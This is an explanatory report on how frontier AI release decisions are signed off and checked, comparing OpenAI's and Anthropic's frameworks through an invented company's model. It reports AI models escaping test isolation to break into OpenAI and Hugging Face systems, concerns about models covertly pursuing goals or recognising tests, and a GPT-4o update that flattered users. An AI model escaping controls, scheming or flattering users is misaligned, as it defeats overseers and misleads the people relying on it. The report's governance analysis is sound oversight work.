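# Who holds final sign-off on frontier AI model releases, and how that power is checked

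## What it means to sign off a model release

Final sign-off on an AI model release is the decision to accept the model's remaining risk and allow its release. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build and sell. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan chemistry experiments, so its makers cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it.

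*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, mostly sets its own limit and then judges whether its model stays within it. It therefore matters a great deal who in the company makes that judgement and whether anyone can stop them.

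### From test results to a decision

Fellgate, an invented company, has a new model called Heron. Its chief executive wants to release Heron next Tuesday, a week after a competitor's launch.

Fellgate has a safety framework (some companies call theirs a scaling policy), which is a published policy that sets out which model capabilities require which protections, and who decides. The framework defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections. One of Fellgate's thresholds concerns biological weapons. It resembles the real ones compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's threshold, for instance, covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind counts the harm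 a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. The baseline matters because almost any new model would seem to add very little compared with last year's models.

Fellgate's testers switch off Heron's protections and get useful weapons advice in 310 of 400 attempts, which puts the model over the threshold. Crossing the threshold does not by itself settle whether Fellgate may release Heron. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers will not release a model that crosses a threshold, or will stop developing it. Others require a particular set of protections at each threshold, which is also Fellgate's approach.

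So its engineers add safeguards. They train Heron to refuse such requests, filter its answers, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and tighten security around the weights, the file of learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. The testers try again and succeed in 6 of 400 attempts.

The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk, termed "leftover risk" in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Six successes in 400 are evidence about this risk but don't measure it, because it also depends on how many people would try, how skilled they are and what they could do with the answers. Attackers will also have years, much longer than the three weeks Fellgate's testers had. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should add a safety margin for gaps like these, including the chance that the tests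 missed some of what the model can do. Developers often leave the margin out, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

In ordinary risk management, a company repeats this cycle of testing and mitigation until the risk is acceptable, and then releases the product. But a person or a committee has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, because the test results alone don't determine that. Heron might also help hackers or manipulate its users. Ziosi and colleagues list it as an open problem how a developer should add up such different risks, and whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model whose other risks are small. Fellgate has no formula for deciding from its test results whether to release Heron.

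Approval can also be partial. Fellgate could offer Heron only to selected customers, which is a limited release, or restrict it to internal use by its own staff. Outsiders know far less about how companies approve internal use, although companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

### Five roles in one decision

On the Thursday before launch, a biologist on Fellgate's testing team finds that the monitoring misses a dangerous request if an attacker splits it into harmless-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts. The biologist thinks the release should wait. Whether it waits depends on the role of the person who raises the objection.

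The biologist's role is **preparing the evidence**. People in this role run the tests and write the report, where the biologist's objection becomes a paragraph on page 41. They have more influence than that suggests, because senior people rarely learn of anything the testers leave out. But Heron will still launch on Tuesday unless somebody else acts on the objection.

Suppose the paragraph persuades Fellgate's safety committee, six senior staff who review the evidence and **recommend** a course of action but cannot decide. The committee advises a month's delay. The chief executive may launch on Tuesday anyway, and the only difference is that a document now records that six colleagues advised against it. How much that could harm the chief executive depends on who will ever read the document.

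The chief executive **decides** whether to launch Heron. If the chief executive shares the biologist's worry, Heron does not launch, even if nobody else agrees. But the chief executive also answers for revenue and for the competitor's head start, and will weigh the objection against both.

A **veto** is the power to prevent a release that the decision-maker wants. If Fellgate's chief risk officer has one, the officer can block Tuesday's launch because of the biologist's objection, even though the chief executive thinks it overblown. If the framework requires the risk officer's signature, an officer who is ill or has not reached page 41 blocks the launch by doing nothing. If the officer instead has 48 hours to object, Heron can be released when that time passes without an objection. Under either rule, the officer needs to know about the launch beforehand to use the veto. A rule that two executives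 must both approve a release gives each of them a veto, even if nobody calls it that.

An **override** is a higher body's reversal of a decision that someone below it has already made. Fellgate's board of directors learns of the hole nine days after launch and orders the chief executive to withdraw Heron. If customers reach Heron through Fellgate's servers, engineers can cut off access quickly, though customers keep the answers they already have. If Fellgate has published the weights for download, the order has almost no effect. An override can also allow a release that was blocked. If the board has the power to reverse the risk officer's veto, it could release Heron after all, and the veto only refers the decision to the board.

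These roles are easy to confuse in a company's policy because "review" and "oversight" could describe nearly all of them. Anthropic's board, for example, receives every approved risk report, but ordinarily only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy, have decided. Someone who knew only that the board receives the report might mistake that for approval.

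### Where the power to decide comes from

The chief executive's authority over Heron comes from the board. If Fellgate, like Anthropic, is a Delaware company, then under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* its board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Under section 142, the bylaws or a board resolution set the duties of officers, including the chief executive. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to directors' duties, hiring and firing executives is the board's job, and directors have to rely on subordinates for much of the rest.

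So the chief executive decides on releases only for as long as the board allows it. Fellgate's directors could pass a resolution at any time that reserves every frontier release decision for themselves. They could also give the decision to a committee of directors, which under section 141(c) can use nearly all of the board's powers but cannot change the bylaws.

The board always has the formal power to block Heron, but using it normally takes a majority vote of the directors at a meeting, and someone first has to tell them there is a question to decide. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. If page 41 were missing from the version the board received, directors who read the rest critically and approved the launch would probably have done nothing legally wrong.

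A court would also be unlikely to reopen the decision. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges do not second-guess directors who decided carefully and in good faith, even if the decision turns out badly, unless a majority of them had a conflict of interest. The rule protects a board that releases Heron after an honest look at the evidence, and it should equally protect a board that holds Heron back and loses a quarter's sales. Directors who say the law required them to release the model therefore have a weak excuse. The excuse is weaker still at a public benefit corporation, where directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock market listing.

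A company can also give others power alongside or above the board's. Its charter can give board powers to another person or let one class of shares elect certain directors. It can do the same by contract. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), a Delaware amendment in effect since August 2024 lets a company make agreements with current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a). The amendment followed a dispute at the investment bank Moelis & Company, whose board needed the founder's consent for various actions. A lower court held those terms void. Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court reversed that ruling in January 2026 because the terms were at most voidable and the challenge had come too late. Although the case did not involve AI, it suggests that a stockholder could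 hold a binding veto over Heron's release if Fellgate agreed to one by contract.

A safety framework normally has no such standing. It is a company document that the company can amend. Anthropic calls its framework "voluntary". The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), last updated in May, lists eight versions since September 2023, and a ninth took effect in July.

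Some of those revisions only clarified wording, but the February 2026 revision went much further. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry because, it says, a developer who paused while others went ahead could leave the world less safe. Two months later, another revision strengthened a check by giving the trustees the power to request outside review of risk reports.

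Fellgate's chief executive therefore has two ways to launch on Tuesday with safeguards that fall short of the framework: persuade whoever holds the veto, or get the framework changed on Monday. How much a veto constrains a launch depends on who may rewrite the document that grants it.

### How safety frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic put the first one into effect on 19 September that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve address accountability and how the company will update the policy, but only nine set conditions for halting a release. Those from Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA do not, though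 Magic's and NVIDIA's set conditions for halting development.

By 2026, publishing a framework was no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with frontier AI laws. Developers still write the frameworks they must follow, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found no rule that sets a substantive standard a model must meet before release.

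The company that built a model like Heron thus still mostly decides whether to release it. The questions for every developer are then who can block a release and what upholds that decision when the people who want the release push back.

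## The evidence behind the decision and the points where approval is needed

By the Thursday when Fellgate's biologist finds the hole in the monitoring, Fellgate has already made several decisions about Heron. Someone let its training continue after the first worrying test results, and someone gave Fellgate's own engineers access to it two months ago. After the launch, someone will decide every few weeks whether to replace it with a slightly different version. Developers have written far more rules for the public launch than for any of these decisions.

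### Training and internal use

A model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it, because developers let it act on computers during training and testing. A rule that applies only at launch does not cover that period. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, the company's models broke into its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards for the tests, and the models got around the controls meant to isolate them.

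By August OpenAI had put its largest reinforcement learning run on hold and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, had not said when it would resume. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. On 28 September the company published guidelines for such runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

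The Chinese business site Wallstreetcn described the procedure in detail (卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*). Once the safety argument for a training run is complete, a different team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the report. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. The run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time.

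This is stricter than OpenAI's rule for releases, where its leadership decides after the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation. But the training rules are guidelines that OpenAI is still putting into practice, and it is still working on a framework to codify them.

Internal use usually comes next. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". It also acknowledges that outsiders know little about it, so some companies may have had rules they never published.

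They give several reasons for treating internal use as a separate decision. The in-house version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers get, and its most valuable use is AI research. Their main worry is that a model could covertly pursue its own goals while helping to build its successors, which tests of what outside users might do with a chatbot could easily miss. Competition also gives a company reason to keep its best model in-house for longer, possibly for the model's whole working life, in which case the company would never make a release decision.

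Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for such covert behaviour before internal use and record which staff may use the model, and for what. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise. The law might already cover some internal use. The researchers examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, some of them only proposals, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use, though that is much weaker than a clear duty.

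OpenAI has since put part of this in writing in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from May 2026 and responds to Californian and European rules. The framework covers released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. A model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the framework does not name the approver. It refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's older safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, for more on deployment decisions. In November OpenAI also published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes alignment tests and close monitoring as the main protections during internal use.

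### Release and later updates

OpenAI's commitment is firmer for external releases. It promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels until further safeguards bring that risk down. The promise also covers limited releases, because the framework applies to any external deployment and lets the company fit the safeguards to how it distributes a model. If Fellgate offered Heron to forty vetted laboratories, its committee would face the same question about residual risk as for a general release, but with far fewer possible attackers to consider.

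The rules loosen again after launch. For models covered by the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. A serious incident could do that, and so could further training that changes the model's capabilities. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is less than a month away. A company that launches models every few weeks could use that last exception repeatedly. None of these rules requires a fresh approval for each changed version, and that gap mattered at OpenAI in April 2025.

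### What the decision-maker reads

Fellgate's chief executive will read a file on the 400 attempts to get weapons advice out of Heron, or more likely a summary of that file, rather than the attempts themselves.

Its first part reports what the model can do, and the company's own testers normally write it. METR found that safety frameworks typically schedule these tests during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools and prompts may later draw out more. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes measuring alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, through fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A good score on a fixed test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

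It also matters whom the testers report to. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president, who reports to the chief research officer, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. An executive responsible for research progress therefore oversees the people whose findings could delay it. A month later the Financial Times reported that the company had spread the work of its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, across other teams. OpenAI disputed that it had disbanded the team and told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

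The safeguard tests come next, in which people try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring. In-house staff do much of this, sometimes with outside help. Outside testing is often optional. Under its governance framework, for example, OpenAI "may" ask independent evaluators to stress-test safeguards or advise on a proposed release. The developer also controls when the outside testers start and what they can see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a closer arrangement that began in November 2026. Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work on the company's premises, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

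The last part is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The most demanding version is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. Heron's might begin with the claim that a novice cannot use it to make a biological weapon. Two narrower claims would support this, that Heron refuses nearly all dangerous requests and that the monitoring catches anyone who keeps trying. The 6 successes in 400 attempts are evidence for the claim about refusals. The claim about monitoring assumes that an attacker uses a single account, but the biologist has just shown that an attacker can use several. Because the main claim depends on the monitoring claim, somebody has to repair the safety case or withdraw it, whereas a list of test scores would only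 record the finding as another result.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for decisions about both development and deployment, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, saying that new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. But David Robinson, who led transparency work on the company's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

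For releases, OpenAI currently promises to document its justification for accepting the risk, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. The requirement to list those conditions is useful. Under it, Fellgate would have had to write down that its monitoring works only against attackers with one account, and someone might then have asked how hard it is for an attacker to open a second account.

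### Thresholds, summaries and deadlines

A complete file can still leave the decision-maker with little to decide, because people lower down have already made the important choices.

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. As a precaution, it has sometimes treated a model as having reached one because it could not rule that out. But the judgment depends on how long and how thoroughly people tested the model. If testers have found no dangerous ability in Heron after five days, it may have none or they may have run out of time, and it may be impossible to tell which from the file.

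The file gets shorter as it moves up to the chief executive. Even if everyone is honest, the biologist's paragraph might become half a sentence in the safety committee's memo ("some monitoring gaps remain") and a yellow square on the chief executive's slide. A separate dissent report helps because it keeps the full objection under its author's name, and someone has to reply to it.

Executives may put a release deadline ahead of an objection even when it reaches them intact. Months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments, two employees warned top executives by e-mail that security was inadequate. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times. OpenAI says it is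 committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

The launch date is probably the most powerful of these influences, because it also limits what testers can find and how long anyone can argue about their findings. The people who set the date are usually the ones who want the product released. OpenAI's first big release under its Preparedness Framework is an example.

### GPT-4o's compressed testing, 2024

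OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, then five months old, required staff to score a new model for several kinds of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could release the model only if every score, with safeguards in place, was "medium" or lower.

Two months after the launch, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that safety staff felt pressed to rush the new tests to meet it. The testers squeezed the catastrophic-risk evaluations into a single week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One insider told the newspaper that OpenAI had basically failed at the process. A member of the Preparedness team agreed that the timing was tight but said a week was enough to finish the tests. A spokesperson said that the launch was stressful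 but the company had not cut corners, and that it had held back some audio and video features for more safety work.

The test results were less clear. In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's safety staff had only nine days for the tests, worked as many as 20 hours a day and did not have time to double-check their results. The early results, from incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough to launch. According to the Journal's sources, a later analysis found that it exceeded the company's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change what people believe and do. OpenAI published its own assessment on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. It rated the model's written persuasion just inside "medium", the highest score that still allowed a release.

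Based on the published scores, a slower process would probably have led to the same decision. The failure was that leaders committed to the date before they had the evidence, so acting on an alarming result would have meant halting a launch that everyone was already preparing for. Neither newspaper named an individual who approved the release. Under the framework, the decision belonged to OpenAI's leadership.

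The member of the Preparedness team told the Post that OpenAI was rethinking its approach and would not repeat that way of working. But testing periods stayed short. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that staff and outside groups had just days to assess new models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which came out on 16 April. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, and one tester said that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only after two months. That account is the best evidence against very short tests, though it comes from a single unnamed tester. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

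Days later the company revised its Preparedness Framework. The new version relied more on automated tests that could keep pace with frequent releases, and it no longer tracked persuasion, the risk on which GPT-4o had scored closest to the limit.

### The sycophantic update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then nearly a year old. The company regarded the change as a routine improvement to ChatGPT's personality and did not announce it in advance. The new training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI later concluded that the new reward had weakened the existing one that limited flattery.

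The update went through a review, which OpenAI described a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The automated test results looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Safety staff checked for dangerous abilities and found no reason to stop the launch. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new version before launch, which it calls a "vibe check", and some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the automated launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, so the testers had no measurements to support their concern.

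When the metrics and the testers disagreed, OpenAI followed the metrics. Its account attributes the decision to launch only to "we". *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation from November 2025, reported that the doubts came from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and that people in the trial had been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The evidence for launching was therefore partly a measure of commercial success, and flattery may well have improved that measure.

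Users noticed within hours and posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised absurd business plans and congratulated someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. On Sunday 27 April the chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that recent updates had made the model too sycophantic, and that night engineers changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

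The company said that launching had been the wrong decision, and it changed its review process. It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new versions early and announce even subtle updates.

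These changes made the testers' unease a formal part of the launch decision, which it had not been in April. The testers still have no veto, because someone at OpenAI judges whether a complaint about behaviour is serious enough to block a launch. The company's 2026 governance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not flattery. An update that changed only ChatGPT's manner would therefore still depend mainly on the launch review that OpenAI sets for itself.

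## Sign-off by named executives at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most explicit published rules on who signs off a frontier release. OpenAI's chief executive decides after an internal group advises, while Anthropic's chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Both sets of rules deal with catastrophic harm.

### OpenAI's advisers and the person they advise

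OpenAI sets out its procedure on one page, Appendix B of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

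The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes it as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. OpenAI's "Leadership", which Appendix B defines as the chief executive or their designee, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and the same executive can reappoint them. The role of chair should rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group can reach a recommendation without a majority.

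Appendix B sets no minimum size for the group and reserves no seat for an outsider. It does not protect members from removal during their one-year term or require OpenAI to publish their names. A member who opposes a launch that the chief executive wants may therefore need the chief executive to reappoint them months later.

The group does decide a few matters itself. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The second power is considerable because a model outside the framework does not have to go through any of the later steps.

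The group first looks at what a model covered by the framework can do. Staff run automated tests and report the results to the group. The group may then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, which could include laboratory studies or outside experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards. It covers how severe harm could occur, the evidence that the safeguards would prevent it, the residual risk and any notable limitations of the information. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release. None of these options is simply to advise against release. Under the framework, the group's recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing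 the risk.

The chief executive or a designee can approve or reject the group's recommendations. That person accepts the residual risk and makes the "go/no-go" decision. Appendix B does not require written reasons for rejecting the group's advice, or require anyone to alert the directors on the Safety and Security Committee to the rejection. The board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but the list of what it will publish does not include the group's recommendation. If the chief executive overruled the group, an employee could therefore find out, but a customer probably could not.

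The chief executive can also decide without the group taking part. Appendix B states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by dragging out its review. That is a sensible precaution, but the appendix does not limit the chief executive's power to cases of delay or to emergencies, so its wording would allow the chief executive to approve a release before the group had met.

The fast-track procedure is for the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for instance because a new finding changes OpenAI's understanding of how safe a model is. The group can then process a report urgently while its chair arranges an immediate response with the chief executive. Appendix B sets no deadline for this. An executive who wanted to launch a model quickly would not need the procedure, because of the rule against filibusters.

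In the same document, OpenAI's security controls for High models call for "multi-person approval and review" when engineers change critical infrastructure. This is stricter than the rule for releasing the model, which needs approval from one person.

### The Irish board and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 but said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach. The newer document has a much lower threshold for harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident) and also covers harmful manipulation. But it leaves the procedure for release decisions to Appendix B.

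Under Appendix B, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the abilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks, but OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. The governance framework requires a written justification for accepting each model's risks, informed by the group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". It is therefore unclear whether the group has to give any advice on manipulation before the chief executive decides.

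The governance framework also divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union, and its board of directors exercises "systemic risk oversight" there. OpenAI does not explain what this oversight involves before a launch, and the framework gives the directors no vote on releases and sets no point at which they must see the evidence. The directors and the Safety and Security Committee receive material changes to the framework "for oversight" rather than for approval.

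The directors of OpenAI Ireland, the company that answers to European regulators, might still be able to refuse to offer a model in Europe. That power would come from company law and the AI Act, not from OpenAI's framework, and it would not stop a launch in the United States. OpenAI Ireland is a subsidiary, so its parent presumably chooses its directors.

OpenAI can change its governance framework and its Preparedness Framework without much outside involvement. The Safety Advisory Group or any of several executives can propose an update to the governance framework, and the legal department runs the process. The group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the usual decision procedure. The chief executive therefore has final say, below the board, over the rules that apply to the chief executive's own decisions.

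On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It said the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The most concrete change was new monitoring software that checks every token (a word or piece of a word) a model produces during training and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The software requires about 20% more computing, and OpenAI made it compulsory for its most capable training runs. The change could improve the evidence that reaches the advisers, but it does not alter who approves a release.

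Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the old framework. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated the upcoming Astra model as the company's first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and linked to the 2025 version of the framework. In that version, OpenAI had predicted that it would update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement since, so Appendix B was probably still in force in early December 2026.

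### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's current rules are in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, still the newest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

Most of the procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. In-house experts draft the report, colleagues check it for gaps and weak reasoning, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

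The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about any development or release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the internal feedback afterwards. Their approval is required only when a comparison with the risks from other AI systems plays a major role in the case for going ahead.

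The RSO also has several duties that the chief executive does not share: approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", checking major contracts against the policy, overseeing its implementation and making judgement calls about what it means. The policy has no matching list for the chief executive, whom it mostly mentions alongside the RSO.

An episode in November 2026 suggests that the power to interpret the policy could matter a great deal. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November, the company disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had. In a safety document dated the day before, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived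 from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research.

Anthropic must obtain outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions. If the company's overall progress meets the threshold but no individual model does, that requirement may not apply. Under the policy, the RSO decides such questions of interpretation.

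Anthropic also releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports, so approving the reports does not amount to approving every release. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not expressly require the chief executive and the RSO to approve the analysis together. The RSO's separate duty to approve relevant releases probably covers these cases, though the policy does not define "relevant". If Anthropic starts using a more dangerous model internally between reports, the next report must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

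### What changed after version 2

The same two people already had the final say under version 2, but they now answer a different question, and the board hears about the decision at a different time.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, a new model needed a full assessment if it was notably more capable than the last model fully assessed. Either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model was enough to require one. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could also order a full assessment at any time. The chief executive and the RSO then determined whether the model was safely below the relevant threshold or, if not, whether Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place.

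That gave a doubtful RSO clear grounds to refuse if the engineers had not finished a safeguard the policy required. Version 3.4 requires a broader judgement, including whether a model's benefits justify its risks. An RSO who wants to refuse must now persuade a chief executive, who may sincerely see the benefits as enormous, that they don't justify the risks. This approach is arguably better, since a checklist can be out of date by the time a model is ready, but it also makes it easier to reach the conclusion the company would like.

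The board also gets less warning. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO had to share a decision to release a model, and the evidence, with the board and the trust before going ahead. Under version 3.4, they share both "promptly" after approving a Risk Report. Directors who learn of a decision beforehand can ask for a delay, which is much easier than asking to withdraw a product that customers already use.

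Under version 3.4, at least 200 Anthropic employees receive the complete Risk Report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions. About once a year, Anthropic also has a third party check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers could find out whether the RSO had signed, but they do not assess whether that decision was right.

### The RSO's job security

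GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists the appointment of an RSO among the commitments in Anthropic's original 2023 policy. Co-founder Sam McCandlish held the job for the first year, and Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024.

The governance section of version 3.4 describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff". It does not specify who designates the officer, how long the designation lasts, who the officer reports to, or who can dismiss the officer. It also allows the RSO to hold another senior job at the company, as McCandlish and Kaplan both did. Anthropic's bylaws or a board resolution could settle some of these points.

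If an employee reports the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient of the report must be a board member. This protects staff if the RSO behaves badly, but an RSO who does the job well has no comparable protection from the chief executive.

The policy also has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. The most natural reading is that both must agree, because the policy gives them both the "ultimate determination" and separately makes the RSO responsible for approving releases. On this reading, either of them can block a release by refusing, so the RSO has a veto, although the policy never uses the word.

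Another possible reading, which fits the wording less well, is that the two decide together as executives usually do, with the more senior one prevailing if they can't agree. The RSO could reject this reading, since interpreting the policy is part of the job. But that power is worth little because the other executive can replace the RSO.

### Heron under OpenAI's rules

Fellgate's chief executive wants to launch Heron on Tuesday, but its advisers want to wait a month. Suppose first that Fellgate has copied OpenAI's rules. The chief executive appointed all six members of the safety committee last January.

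On Friday the committee receives a corrected report on Heron's safeguards, which now includes the biologist's finding about attackers with several accounts. The committee finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends that engineers spend a month linking related accounts, or that Fellgate launch on Tuesday only to forty vetted laboratories. Under the rules, neither the biologist nor the committee can do anything more, and the launch is still planned.

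On Monday morning the chief executive reads the recommendation and rejects it, which the framework allows. Fellgate may not release a model over the threshold without sufficient safeguards, but the chief executive has the final say on whether they are sufficient. The chief executive may decide that six successes in 400 attempts is good enough, even if everyone on the committee disagrees. This is the first point at which anyone can stop Heron, and only the chief executive, who wants to launch it, can do so.

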